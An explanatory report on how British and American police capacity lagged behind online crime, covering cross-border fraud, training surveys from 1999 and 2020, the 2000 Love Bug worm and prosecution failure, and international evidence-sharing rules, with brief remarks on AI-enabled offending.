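# How police fell behind early internet crime, and what that suggests about AI-enabled offending

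## What police capacity means and why online crime strains it

Cybercrime is crime in which computers, networks or data are central to the offence. It includes a hacker in another country stealing a company's files, as well as much older offences, such as fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, that offenders have moved online. Police forces began to see large numbers of these crimes in the 1990s. Their officers, laws and reporting systems had developed to deal with crimes in which the victim and offender were usually in the same town, and police in Britain and the United States have been trying to catch up ever since. Offenders now also use artificial intelligence to write messages, clone voices and break into systems, which raises the question of whether police will fall behind again in the same ways.

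Police capacity is the ability of a police system to learn of crimes and handle the resulting cases with the staff and tools it has. It has five parts. Police need reports, since most investigations start when somebody tells them about a crime. They need a law that makes the conduct an offence. They need jurisdiction, which means both the legal right to take a case and a practical way to reach a suspect and evidence that may be elsewhere. They need staff with the right skills. Finally, they need to be able to process cases, which means deciding which to pursue and in what order (triage), closing the rest, examining evidence, and building files that prosecutors can use. Because a case depends on all five, a force that is strong in four of them can still fail.

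### A burglary

When someone breaks into a house in an English town to steal, the householder rings the police. A call handler asks what happened, assesses the risk to the caller and decides how quickly an officer should attend. The Theft Act 1968 plainly covers the offence. Jurisdiction is also clear, because the house, the neighbours who may have seen something and, very likely, the burglar are all in the area of one of the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales. A uniformed officer takes the first account, a crime scene investigator may look for fingerprints, and a detective or response officer then takes over the case. If police identify a suspect, the investigator examines phones, assembles a file and asks prosecutors to decide whether to charge.

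Much of this works badly. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *The police response to burglary, robbery and other acquisitive crime* (2022) that call handlers gave no advice on preserving the scene in 71% of the burglary reports that inspectors read. Detectives were so scarce that some forces gave burglaries to uniformed response officers, who had to drop them whenever an emergency came in. In some forces, a fingerprint identification could take more than six months. One victim of a £10,000 burglary told the call handler about a similar break-in six months earlier. Nobody checked, and a desk-based investigator closed the case without investigating further.

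In the year to March 2026, police in England and Wales charged or summonsed a suspect in 5.0% of residential burglaries and closed 72.4% without identifying anyone (Home Office, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*, 2026). The median case took 18 days to reach an outcome, or 56 days where the outcome was a charge.

Local crime also strains police capacity. Police did not solve most burglaries in the past, so a fair comparison with online crime shouldn't assume they did. But even when a burglary investigation fails, everyone involved knows which force was responsible, which law applied, and where the evidence was.

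In her 2004 article *Distributed Security*, the American law professor Susan Brenner argued that local policing rests on four assumptions about crime: that victim and offender are close to each other, that an offender harms one victim at a time, that crimes involve physical acts that take time and leave traces, and that crime falls into patterns police chiefs can use to decide where to send officers. Burglary fits all four assumptions. Nearly a quarter of the thefts, burglaries and robberies that HMICFRS studied happened in 5% of local areas, and after a break-in, homes within 400 metres face a higher risk for about six weeks.

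### A fraud in four places

Suppose a man in Leeds pays £8,000 for a van advertised on a sales website, but the van does not exist. The seller lives in Montreal, the money goes to an account at a bank in Dublin, and the website and the seller's messages are stored on a server in California. This example is invented, but its type is common. Fraud makes up 44% of the crime measured by the official victim survey of England and Wales, according to the Home Office's policy paper on police reform, *From local to national* (2026).

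The buyer may never tell the police. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime*, a guide for prosecutors, gives several reasons why victims do not report crimes. Some think the loss is trivial or do not recognise it as a crime. Others get their money back from the bank, and then neither they nor the bank may bother to report it. Companies fear for their reputation. In the United States, the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) describes a further obstacle: a local force may refer a victim to a consumer organisation, which then suggests contacting the local force.

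The reporting gap is the difference between the crimes that happen and those that reach the police. In online crime, this gap hides the scale of an offender's activity as well as individual cases. Software lets an offender start a fraud and leave it running, as Brenner noted, so one seller may have taken money from two hundred people in two hundred towns. An officer in Leeds who receives only one report would see a dispute over the sale of a van, with no sign of the other victims.

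In English law, the Fraud Act 2006 covers the seller's conduct, but other online conduct fits existing offences less well. Confidential information, for instance, is not property under the Theft Act, so somebody who reads and uses another person's data has not stolen it, and prosecutors have to turn to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Brenner pointed out that if the offender's own country has no suitable law, it may be unable to prosecute or to cooperate in an extradition.

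English courts have fairly broad jurisdiction over cases like this. They apply English criminal law where a "substantial measure" of the activities that make up the crime takes place in England, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal accepted jurisdiction over a man who had published racially inflammatory material through a server in California. But jurisdiction does not by itself get the seller to Leeds or give police access to the server. When someone abroad must be compelled to hand over evidence, police usually rely on mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case. That could mean one request to Ireland for the bank records, another to the United States for the messages, and a third to Canada if the first two identify the seller.

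American law forbids US companies to give the content of messages directly to a foreign government, and Deedman and Propp (2025), in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, report that American officials often needed many months to answer a formal request. Police can face the same obstacle when the crime itself is local. Richard Downing of the US Justice Department, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing Delivers Remarks*, gave the example of a killing in London where an American company holds the messages between suspect and victim. Brenner quotes an example in which a stalker in Brooklyn threatens somebody in Manhattan by email, routing the message through Argentina, France and Norway. The New York police may need help from all three countries just to learn that their suspect is in New York, and by then the records may be gone, since internet providers do not keep everything.

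This problem has partly eased. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British authorities can send their demands directly to American companies, though this does not help with the bank in Dublin. By October 2024 they had made 20,104 requests, fewer than 1% of them for material to use at trial. Most relied on interception warrants, and British criminal courts can hear the resulting material only in unusual circumstances. In those first two years, the agreement therefore helped police find and follow suspects far more than it helped prosecutors convict them.

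Police also need staff who know what evidence to ask for. Investigating online crime calls for digital forensics, the recovery and examination of evidence from computers, phones and online accounts, and police compete with private employers for the people who can do it. HMICFRS's *Cyber* (2023), based on visits to forces and national agencies in the spring of 2019, reported that about 30% of the posts in Britain's national cybercrime unit were vacant. Most of the local and regional teams visited had done little or no analysis of demand, and the money available was often the main consideration in setting staff numbers.

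Then the case joins a queue. Seventeen forces could not tell those inspectors with any confidence how many hacking and malware investigations they had, so they could not have known whether the queue was growing. Staff often described such cases as a lower priority than firearms, drugs or the sexual exploitation of children. A fraud involving a van that never existed would probably be a low priority too.

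Brenner's account has held up well on distance and scale. She also argued that resources adequate for ordinary crime become inadequate once online crime is added, though the burglary figures suggest they were not adequate even for ordinary crime. She was rightly unsure whether online crime follows patterns. It falls into recognisable types, and she could already name hacking, fraud and child exploitation as the main ones, but it does not cluster by neighbourhood, which is how police forces deploy their officers. Fraud, at least, still has a physical constraint, because the money has to arrive somewhere. The Crown Prosecution Service recommends following the payment trail as one way to tie a suspect to the crime, and in the Leeds case the account in Dublin is probably the best lead.

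### Cyber-dependent, cyber-enabled and AI-enabled crime

The van fraud is a cyber-enabled crime, meaning an older kind of crime that computers make easier or larger in scale. People can commit cyber-dependent crime only with computers, and a computer is also the target. Examples include hacking, malware (software written to do damage or steal data) and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The distinction matters because the two call for different laws and often different specialists, though many offenders commit both, for example by breaking into a company's email account and then sending its customers false invoices.

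Neither term covers every case that involves a digital device. A burglary caught on a doorbell camera, for example, is still a burglary. The Home Office estimates that over 90% of crimes now have a digital element, and when it published that figure, about 20,000 devices were waiting for forensic examination in England and Wales.

AI-enabled crime is crime in which the offender uses AI tools, and it falls into both categories. An offender can use a cloned voice to persuade a grandmother to send money, which is fraud, or an AI system to find a way into a company's network, which is hacking. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a 2025 study by the university and the Alan Turing Institute. The study found that growth in AI-enabled crime was most evident in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing (messages that trick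 people into giving up passwords or bank details) and romance scams. Europol, the EU's police agency, also treats AI as a tool for crime. The full title of its report *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) lists AI with encryption and proxies, which hide where a user is, as things that are expanding cybercrime.

The law therefore already covers most of these offences, whatever the tool, which affects how to count them. An earlier National Academies panel recommended that American police record the ordinary offence, such as extortion or fraud, and add a flag if computers were integral to it. A second flag for AI would follow the same logic, but it would undercount badly because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing message.

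### Why a small shortfall matters

A police unit that received 100 cases a month and cleared 90 would have a backlog of 120 after a year. If it received 150 a month and still cleared 90, the backlog would be 720, six times as large.

The backlog equals the number of months multiplied by the difference between monthly arrivals and clearances, and that difference has grown from 10 cases to 60. If the unit takes cases in order, somebody who reports a crime at the end of the year waits about six weeks when 100 cases arrive each month and eight months when 150 do. An 11% increase in output would have prevented a backlog at 100 arrivals a month, but at 150 the unit needs two-thirds more output just to stop the backlog from growing. To work off the 720 waiting cases over the following year as well, it would have to clear 210 a month, more than double the 90 it clears now.

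The sixfold jump depends on the unit having almost kept up before. A unit in that position looks healthy, but a rise in arrivals multiplies its backlog more than it would for a unit already far behind. If this unit had cleared only 60 cases a month, the same rise would have taken its backlog from 480 to 1,080, a little more than double.

Real units rarely let 720 cases pile up, because they can close cases that nobody has properly examined. If this unit closed 60 cases a month without examining them, it would report no backlog, but 720 victims a year would get no investigation. A short queue can therefore hide cases that were never investigated. The model also assumes that the unit works at a constant speed, but better software, including AI, can make it faster. The British government has promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing. The model leaves out prevention too, such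 as a bank blocking the payment to Dublin so that the case never reaches the unit.

The model makes two further simplifications that matter especially for online crime. It counts only reported crimes as arrivals, so a rise in crime may not appear in it at all if many crimes go unreported. It also treats every report as a separate job, even though two hundred complaints about one seller need only one investigation if someone notices the connection.

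### The choice of cases

Each of the nine cases that follow shows at least one of the five parts of capacity missing or under strain, and each has a public record of how police or others responded. Most are British or American because inspectorates, auditors and statistical agencies in those countries publish their findings, including unflattering ones.

This way of choosing cases has limits. Inspectors look for faults, and forces that coped leave few records, so the cases can show how police fell behind but not how often. They also reveal little about police in poorer countries, who faced the same offenders with far less money. The records contain much better data on staff, queues and arrests than on crime. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that the United States still lacked comprehensive and reliable data on cybercrime, and the Home Office left fraud and computer misuse out of its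 2026 outcome figures while the City of London Police moved to a new reporting system. The record for the two AI cases covers only a few years, and part of it comes from the companies whose products offenders misused.

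## American state and local police: the training gap measured in 1998–2000

In autumn 1998 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, funded a one-year study of what state and local police needed to deal with "electronic crime". The term covered cyber-dependent crimes such as hacking and cyber-enabled ones such as fraud and child pornography. A federally led training consortium had asked for the study. The consortium had already held focus groups with just over 30 police chiefs, who said that managers, politicians and the public knew little about the problem and that there were too few courses to meet demand.

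*State and Local Law Enforcement Needs to Combat Electronic Crime* (Stambaugh, Beaupre and colleagues) summarized the results in August 2000. The full version, *Electronic Crime Needs Assessment for State and Local Law Enforcement*, by the same group, followed in March 2001.

### Who took part

The researchers held workshops around the country in March 1999 and heard from 126 people in 114 agencies, including city and state police, sheriffs' departments, prosecutors and crime laboratories. Groups of three to six talked for about three hours, and others gave individual interviews of about 90 minutes. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks, and some participants were blunt. Asked about management's awareness of electronic crime, one replied, "Can you say 'ostrich'?"

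Stambaugh and colleagues called this a "representative national inventory" in the brief, but they chose people for their work on electronic crime and acknowledged in the full report that they did not attempt a strictly representative sample. This was sensible because they wanted to hear from agencies with some experience, and a town of 40,000 people usually had too few cases to justify a special unit.

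The selection probably made American police look better prepared than they were. Where these agencies reported a shortage, the typical department was probably worse off. But computer crime investigators may overrate the importance of computer crime compared with other crimes, and they stood to gain from a report that recommended more money.

Even in this group, 77% said their agency gave electronic crime a low or medium priority, although cases involving child pornography often ranked higher. Half of the agencies had an electronic crime unit, though some units consisted of one investigator. About a third belonged to a task force with other agencies. Task forces were much more common in the West, which the researchers thought might reflect the interests of Silicon Valley companies.

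### The Critical Ten

The participants named more than 100 needs, which the researchers reduced to a "Critical Ten". These fall into six groups.

| Group | Needs among the Critical Ten | What participants reported in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Uniform courses and certification; a directory of training and experts | 37% of agencies gave front-line staff basic training in computer crime and evidence |
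| Tools | Up-to-date investigative and forensic equipment | 75% of agencies lacked the tools to detect and identify intrusions |
| Data | Better crime data; public awareness | Most believed that victims reported only a small share of computer crime |
| Law | Updated laws, uniform across states | 66% said the law had not kept pace |
| Management | Support from senior managers; help in setting up units and task forces; research on how to organise a unit | 84 of 122 said managers were unaware or only somewhat aware of the issues |
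| Industry | Cooperation with technology companies | Most said police units and companies worked almost entirely apart |

The tools were often years out of date. An investigator might have a computer with a four-gigabyte drive and need to copy a suspect's 12-gigabyte drive. Purchasing rules could delay new equipment by six months or more, and 44 participants said they frequently or always used their own.

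The full report gives an example of the legal problem, in which a fraud is too small for federal investigators and out of reach for the state. Twenty people in Missouri each pay $250 to a website in Florida for a computer that never arrives. The total loss is $5,000, but the FBI in St. Louis does not want fraud cases below $25,000. Missouri's attorney general can send a subpoena to the website's internet provider, but no formal mechanism exists to enforce it in Florida.

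Weak penalties also gave police managers little reason to spend money on computer crime. One participant said managers saw little point in paying for computers and training to get misdemeanour convictions when an officer on foot could make felony drug arrests.

Stambaugh and colleagues warned that electronic crime would outpace the resources of most state and local agencies unless a national effort began soon.

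### Why chiefs did not fund units

No one systematically collected figures on electronic crime, so police chiefs who wanted more detectives for it could not show the city council how many such crimes there were, as they could for homicides or drug crimes. The FBI's incident-reporting system had a single question about whether the offender had used a computer, and companies often wrote off their losses or dealt with an offender privately.

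Because few computer crimes were reported, investigators found it hard to justify requests for staff and equipment. Departments without specialist staff were less likely to recognise these crimes or encourage victims to report them, so the figures stayed low and chiefs still had no reason to fund a unit.

The first part of this loop is well supported. Several participants said they could not persuade managers without data, and the chiefs in the earlier focus groups also described awareness among managers as low. The chiefs' agreement matters because only 4% of workshop participants were chiefs, so most of the criticism of managers came from their subordinates.

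The last part of the loop is weaker. Participants blamed the reporting gap mainly on victims, particularly companies, and a police unit could have only partly closed it. Some managers understood the problem well but had no money, and chiefs who supported a unit often had to take staff from other work. The chapter *Law Enforcement Perceptions of Computer Crime* suggests that failed prosecutions may also have led agencies to give these cases a low priority. With better statistics, chiefs could have made a stronger case, but they would still have needed money for officers.

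### The training bodies

The National Cybercrime Training Partnership, which had asked for the study, began in 1996 under another name. The Justice Department's computer crime section led it, and the National White Collar Crime Center in West Virginia ran its operations. *NCTP Helps State and Local Police Combat Cybercrime* (Johnston, 2002) described the partnership's free videos on electronic crime scenes, a CD course to help public officials understand the problem, and a 40-hour class in recovering data for investigators who already knew the basics.

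Participants in the 1999 workshops named more than two dozen other sponsors of training, including the FBI and several professional associations, and 75% had received some. But training mostly went to specialists and seldom to the patrol officers who might be the first to handle a victim's computer. Federal courses were well regarded but had limited places, and many agencies could not afford the airfare.

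The National Institute of Justice set up a programme to address the needs the study had identified, and a team of specialists called the Electronic Crime Partnership Initiative. Neither changed things quickly. Nextgov's *Law enforcement needs resources to fight electronic crime* (2005) reported that experts still saw a lack of reliable statistics on the frequency and impact of electronic crime.

A year later, *Digital Evidence* (Ritter, 2006), published in the institute's own journal, reported that progress "continues to be slow". Certification of forensic examiners varied widely, and there was none for investigators of high-tech crime. Internet providers often took several weeks to answer a subpoena, and the initiative was still looking for a way to make states honour each other's warrants. Its head, a former New Jersey detective, warned that within a couple of years police would be so far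 behind that they would never catch up.

That was the second warning of a closing window in six years, and neither included a way to measure whether it had closed. Both came from organisations that provided or promoted training. Even so, the needs Ritter described in 2006 were largely those on the 2000 list.

Federal training later expanded. The Secret Service's National Computer Forensics Institute teaches state and local officers, prosecutors and judges. According to the IACP Cyber Center's *Free Training for Law Enforcement*, a guide from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the federal government pays for their courses, travel and lodging, and in some classes their equipment. By 2015 the FBI also had a free certification programme for cyber investigators, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Cyber Training for Law Enforcement Call to Action* (2015). Cost had been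 one of the main complaints in 1999, and these programmes largely removed it for officers who could get a place.

### Twenty years later

In November 2020 Moloney, a doctoral researcher at Colorado State University, emailed a questionnaire to 12,947 city and county police agencies. *Exploring the Cybercrime Capacity and Capability of Local Law Enforcement Agencies* (Moloney, 2021) draws on 855 usable responses and interviews with people from 23 of the agencies.

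About 7% of the agencies he contacted responded, so those with strong views on cybercrime may be over-represented. He also set aside 69 agencies that did not investigate cybercrime or take complaints about it. But unlike the 1999 group, the sample was fairly similar to American police agencies overall in size and budget.

Of the agencies that answered the question, 88% had no cybercrime unit or dedicated group of investigators. Of those without one, 94% had no plans to create one in the next year. Three-quarters said they lacked the technology to investigate cybercrime effectively, and 66% said they lacked the staff. Only about one agency in ten had cybercrime among its top three priorities.

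The researchers in 1999 looked for agencies with experience, so the figures of half and 12% don't show that the share of agencies with a unit fell. Moloney's agencies were also mostly small. Nearly four in five had 50 officers or fewer, and a department of ten probably shouldn't have its own cybercrime unit.

A better test for small departments is whether they can use another agency's unit. Many participants in 1999 wanted this and called for regional task forces. Moloney found that 65% of agencies took part in no regional, state or federal cybercrime task force. The 1999 figure was about the same, but it came from a group chosen for its experience. If ordinary agencies had caught up with that group by 2020, access to task forces had probably grown, though most agencies still did not belong to one.

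Cybercrime investigators still received little training. In 85.5% of agencies, they received less than six months of specialised training, though that is a demanding threshold because it groups agencies that gave a two-month course with those that gave none. Stronger evidence of the gap is that 77% of agencies required no annual refresher training, even though phones and software change every year.

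When Moloney also asked agencies without a unit why they didn't have one, 82% cited too few officers or experienced investigators, 69% cited money, and 65% said they had too few incidents. Only 11% cited a lack of will. The answer about incidents fits the loop that participants described in 1999, since a department that hears of few crimes sees little need for a unit. But many small towns may really have had few incidents, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

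His interviews give clearer evidence that the loop survived. A detective in a southeastern county said the previous sheriff had accepted a simple cost analysis, but the new one wanted "actual data and results", and a proposal for a five-person unit had stalled. The head of a unit in a large southwestern county said his team brought in no cash or cars and had spent about $75,000 in a year on data storage alone. Drug squads, by contrast, can point to what they seize, and in 1999 one participant had said that forfeitures from other kinds of crime funded his electronic crime work.

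That supervisor's storage bill also shows why agencies keep needing new tools. His unit had accumulated almost 200 terabytes of data in under three and a half years, and one large case could take up 20 terabytes. An agency with enough storage in 1999 would have needed to expand it several times since.

### Keeping people after training them

In the 1999 workshops, nearly 80% of participants said they could not, or might not be able to, advance in their careers and stay in electronic crime work. One said a promotion would send him back to patrol. Another had lost two highly trained people to promotion and did not know how to replace them. Private companies also hired away trained investigators by offering higher pay and often shorter hours.

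The southwestern county supervisor whom Moloney interviewed had tried to solve this by requiring new members of his unit, who trained for at least two years, to commit to staying for five. If everyone left after five years, two-fifths of the unit would be in training at any one time. If they left after three, two-thirds would be, and the agency would get one year of fully trained work from each person instead of three, for the same training cost. Trainees do some useful work, so the real loss is smaller, but a promotion policy can still waste much of a training budget.

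Recruitment is difficult for a related reason. The same supervisor said that people who love computers can earn far more at Amazon or Google, while a police department first expects them to go through the academy and work on patrol. Hiring civilians would avoid those requirements. Experts disagreed in 1999 about whether forensic laboratories should employ civilian technicians or trained detectives. At least one small suburban department that Moloney studied had taught civilian staff to extract data from phones.

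Heavy workloads also drive people out. In a southwestern city force of 5,000 officers, a financial and cybercrime unit of six people received about 1,770 cases a month, or 295 each. The supervisor estimated that a quarter were true cybercrimes and doubted that even 100 staff would be enough. Better training would help the six work faster but could not make up a shortfall of that size. The unit triaged its cases, and the supervisor admitted to having become "jaded and disillusioned".

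### Where capacity did grow

Large departments are the clearest exception. In federal survey figures that Moloney cites, 78% of local police departments serving more than 100,000 people had a specialised cybercrime unit, compared with 18% of smaller ones. Fewer than 3% of the smaller departments had anyone working in such a unit full time.

The FBI expanded its cybercrime capacity faster than local police did. According to the National Law Enforcement Museum, its San Francisco office set up a small high-tech theft squad in the mid-1990s, and by 2002 the bureau had a Cyber Division with its own assistant director. Online child exploitation drew in far more local agencies than any other kind of online crime. *Exploring Cybercrime Capabilities*, a study of cybercrime units, cites the main child-exploitation task force programme's claim to involve more than 5,400 agencies. That fits the 1999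 workshops, where these were the cases managers already took seriously.

A few smaller departments also did well. Moloney describes a mid-sized southwestern city whose cybercrime unit had survived five changes of leadership, received more money than any team except SWAT, and examined evidence for the FBI. Its supervisor credited leaders who had realised early that cybercrime would grow and acted on it. A large computer manufacturer that had arrived about 20 years earlier also helped, by raising the city's tax revenue and, as a constant target for fraud and attacks, giving detectives enough work to justify a unit.

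Other well-equipped agencies also credited a chief or sheriff who saw the need early, often after working in a larger force. These accounts come partly from the leaders themselves, so they may overstate the role of leadership. But in the southwestern city, at least, the department had both money and a visible caseload, a combination most agencies in the 1999 study lacked.

### Training for AI

Moloney's survey closed almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so it shows how prepared local police were just before offenders gained wide access to AI tools. The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, has since argued that police lack a strategy for preparing to adopt AI, and it lists workforce training among the first steps. It also points to agencies that are ahead, including a test laboratory in Georgia and a department that built its own AI tools for a fraction of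 what a vendor would have charged.

That work concerns police use of AI, which is a different skill from investigating a cloned voice or an AI-assisted intrusion. An officer who can use AI to draft a report may still not know what evidence to preserve when a victim says that her son's voice on the phone was fake. Both kinds of training would take time from the same officers, and in 2020 most agencies did not require even a yearly refresher on digital evidence.

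## The Love Bug, 2000: a suspect found but no law to charge him

In 2000, most American police departments lacked the staff and tools to investigate computer crime. In May of that year, the Love Bug became the most disruptive computer crime yet. Investigators in the Philippines had a suspect within days, but then found that their country had no law against hacking.

On 4 May, office workers in Asia began receiving emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", usually from somebody they knew. The attachment looked like a text file but was a program. On Windows computers with Microsoft's Outlook email software, it tried to send itself to every address in the user's address books, overwrite picture, video and music files, and install a second program that stole passwords. The press called it the Love Bug. It was a worm, meaning software that spreads itself through networks, and also a virus because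 it destroyed files.

### The warning

Melissa, a similar virus from 1999, had appeared on a weekend and mailed itself to only the first 50 addresses it found. The Love Bug mailed itself to every address it found and arrived on a working day, so it spread through Asian and European offices while most Americans slept.

A presidential directive of 1998 had made the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center responsible for warning government and business of computer attacks. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, described the centre's response to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony appears in USIS's *GAO Official on Impact of "I Love You" Virus* (2000), a US government news release. At about 3 a.m. Washington time, an information-sharing group for financial companies alerted its members to the worm. Somebody from industry told the FBI centre about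 it at 5:45. Its staff spent about two hours looking for confirmation and found one reference in public sources and nothing from intelligence, defence or police contacts. At 7:40 two Defense Department sources reported that the worm was spreading through the military's computers, and the centre alerted the office that warned civilian agencies. The centre posted a short notice on its website at 11 a.m. and advice on dealing with the worm at 10 p.m.

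By then most agencies had found out about the worm themselves. Of the 20 that Brock's team asked, 12 had first heard from their own users and only two from the government's warning office.

The centre had good reason to check, because antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them fairly harmless, and people would soon have ignored its warnings if it had issued one for each. But official alerts also had to go through review and approval. Brock's colleague Keith Rhodes told a House subcommittee that a snippet from CNN was in many ways more valuable than official channels, according to Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy*.

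An earlier warning would probably have helped some agencies. A software vendor warned the Federal Emergency Management Agency at 7:46, and the agency limited the damage by restricting what its firewalls let through. Seven of the 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they did not use Outlook. Some agencies tried to block the worm by filtering out emails that contained its name, which also blocked emails about how to deal with it.

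Nobody knows what the Love Bug cost. Early estimates ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock said his office had no basis for choosing among them. Most press reports gave figures of $6 billion to $10 billion, but these depended on guesses about lost working time. Infection counts were also uncertain. One Nextgov story reported 47 million infected computers, while Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* reported that the worm reached about 84 million users and affected 2.5 to 3 million.

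### The suspect

Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in an apartment in the Philippines. On 8 May, agents of the National Bureau of Investigation raided the apartment. They seized 17 diskettes, telephones and computer accessories but found no computer or modem, as CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported. They arrested one resident, Reonel Ramones, and released him a day later for lack of evidence.

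Suspicion then centred on Onel de Guzman, aged 23, the brother of Ramones's girlfriend. He had failed to graduate from a Manila computer college after his professors rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. The professors noticed that the worm resembled the proposed program. De Guzman said he might have released the worm by accident and refused to say whether he had written it.

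The agents now needed an offence to charge, and settled on a 1998 law against the fraudulent use of "access devices", such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. Within weeks, the country's chief state counsel, Elmer Bautista, ruled that the law did not apply because a hacker's intention was "not to defraud but to destroy files", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*. That description did not fit the Love Bug well, since the worm tried to collect passwords. But the law covered using passwords to get money, goods or services, and investigators would have had to show that de Guzman meant to do that.

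Cutler (2000) reported for the Voice of America, in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, that an electronic commerce bill covering hacking had been before the Philippine Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. Congress passed the bill about a month after the worm spread, and President Estrada signed it in June. The law could not apply to de Guzman because the Philippine constitution, like most, forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them.

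On 29 June the bureau charged him anyway, with theft and with breaking the 1998 law. Prosecutors dismissed all the charges on 21 August because they agreed with Bautista about the 1998 law and found too little evidence of theft. By then de Guzman had received several job offers, at least one from a company in Silicon Valley.

Cutler probably overstated the strength of the investigation in writing that the Philippines had the suspect and the evidence and lacked only the law. The agents had a telephone line and a thesis proposal but no computer, and a man who says he released a worm by accident has a defence to most hacking charges. With a hacking law in force, prosecutors could have brought a case, but they might still have lost it.

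The late warning from Washington and the lack of a law in the Philippines were separate failures. A notice at six in the morning would have spared some American offices disruption, but it would not have helped prosecute de Guzman. Even if the Philippine Congress had passed its bill in 1996, the worm might have spread just as fast.

### Why the United States could not simply ask for him

The United States had a federal computer crime law dating from the 1980s, and many of the worm's victims were American. But extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another country, normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. The offences need not have the same name, so an act that one country calls computer trespass and the other calls unauthorised access usually qualifies.

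The rule exists because a state uses its own police, courts and cells to extradite someone, and most states will not lock up a person for something their own law allows. It also protects people, because without it a government that made blasphemy or criticism of its president a crime could demand the arrest of anyone who committed it abroad.

Philippine justice officials had decided that the law in force in May 2000 did not cover hacking, so an American request to extradite de Guzman would very probably have failed. The June law might not have changed that, because some courts require the conduct to have been a crime in both countries when it took place. Britain's House of Lords did so in 1999 in the case of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet.

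The legal experts Cutler cited warned that countries without computer crime laws could become havens for offenders because computer attacks, unlike robbery or murder, were not crimes everywhere.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a body for legal cooperation and human rights that is separate from the European Union, was already drafting the Convention on Cybercrime when the Love Bug spread. It opened the treaty for signature in Budapest in November 2001, a year and a half later.

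The treaty fills the gap in the law by requiring every member to create a common set of offences, including breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data or systems, and computer-related fraud. Releasing the Love Bug on purpose would fall under the articles on damaging data and systems. Because all members have these offences, hacking cases can easily meet the dual criminality test.

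Evidence can disappear before a foreign court acts, so members must also be able to order a company to preserve data quickly. When one member asks another to do this, the company keeps the data for at least 60 days while the first country prepares its formal request, and then until the second country decides on it. Because the company does not hand over the data at this stage, members agreed to preserve it on few conditions, and for most requests they do not require dual criminality.

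Finally, each member runs a contact point that foreign investigators can call at any hour. It can arrange for data to be preserved, give technical advice and help locate suspects.

By August 2026, 82 countries had joined the convention, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026). Together, the Philippine law of 2000 and the convention closed the gap that freed de Guzman. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, took part in the drafting but never signed. The convention does not bind non-members, so police who cannot arrest an offender in a non-member country often seize his servers in other countries instead.

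### How a request for evidence travels

Prosecutors cannot use a preserved file until they receive it, and the convention relies on mutual legal assistance to get it to them. A typical British request to the United States for someone's emails goes through six stages.

1. The investigator works out which company holds the emails and asks for their preservation.
2. A prosecutor or court writes a letter of request setting out the suspected offence, the facts, the material wanted and its relevance to the case.
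3. The letter goes to a central authority, usually in the Home Office, which sends it to its counterpart in the US Justice Department.
4. American officials check it against the treaty and their own law. If the facts are too thin, they send it back for more.
5. An American prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant. The contents of emails require probable cause, a stricter test than police in many countries have to meet at home.
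6. The company hands over the emails, and officials return them by the same route.

The procedure takes ten months on average, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence*. Review by lawyers in both countries is a real safeguard, but an investigator often can't write the second request until the first has been answered. Tracing Brenner's Brooklyn stalker through three countries, one request at a time, would take two and a half years at that average speed.

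Britain's 2022 agreement with the United States lets British police skip most of these stages when dealing with American companies. Police elsewhere often still depend on the letters.

### The EU's direct orders

The European Union has tried to remove the foreign government from the procedure almost entirely. Under a 2023 regulation, a judge in one member state can send a European Production Order to a company's representative in another, and the company must produce the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A Preservation Order requires the company to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. The rules cover any provider with a substantial connection to the EU, including American ones, and a company that refuses may face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

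*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains the limits on these orders. Prosecutors can approve orders for a customer's name and account details, but only a judge or court can approve one for the content of messages or for records of who contacted whom. The offence must then usually carry a possible sentence of at least three years, though certain computer crimes qualify regardless. In specified cases, authorities in the country where the company has its representative also receive notice and can refuse the order, for example to protect press freedom or prevent a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The orders do not cover live interception or financial services. If a French buyer had sent money to a Dublin bank for a van that did not exist, the orders would help little, because police would still need to get the bank records another way.

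Ten days is much shorter than ten months, although the first is a legal deadline and the second a measured average. The rules began to apply in full everywhere in the EU except Denmark on 18 August 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026), but many governments weren't ready. Each state also had to pass a law by February on how companies appoint their representatives. In March the European Commission began proceedings against 22 states that had not reported doing so, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026). By August eleven states had passed laws, six had drafts and ten showed no public progress, according to a count by the law firm Bird & Bird in Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*.

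Police must address an order to a company's representative, and in the Commission's informal view they cannot yet do so if that representative would be in a state without the law. The Netherlands does not expect its legislation to be in force until early 2027, and the computer system for sending orders was not working on the first day, as Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported. Authorities can use secure email and similar channels in the meantime.

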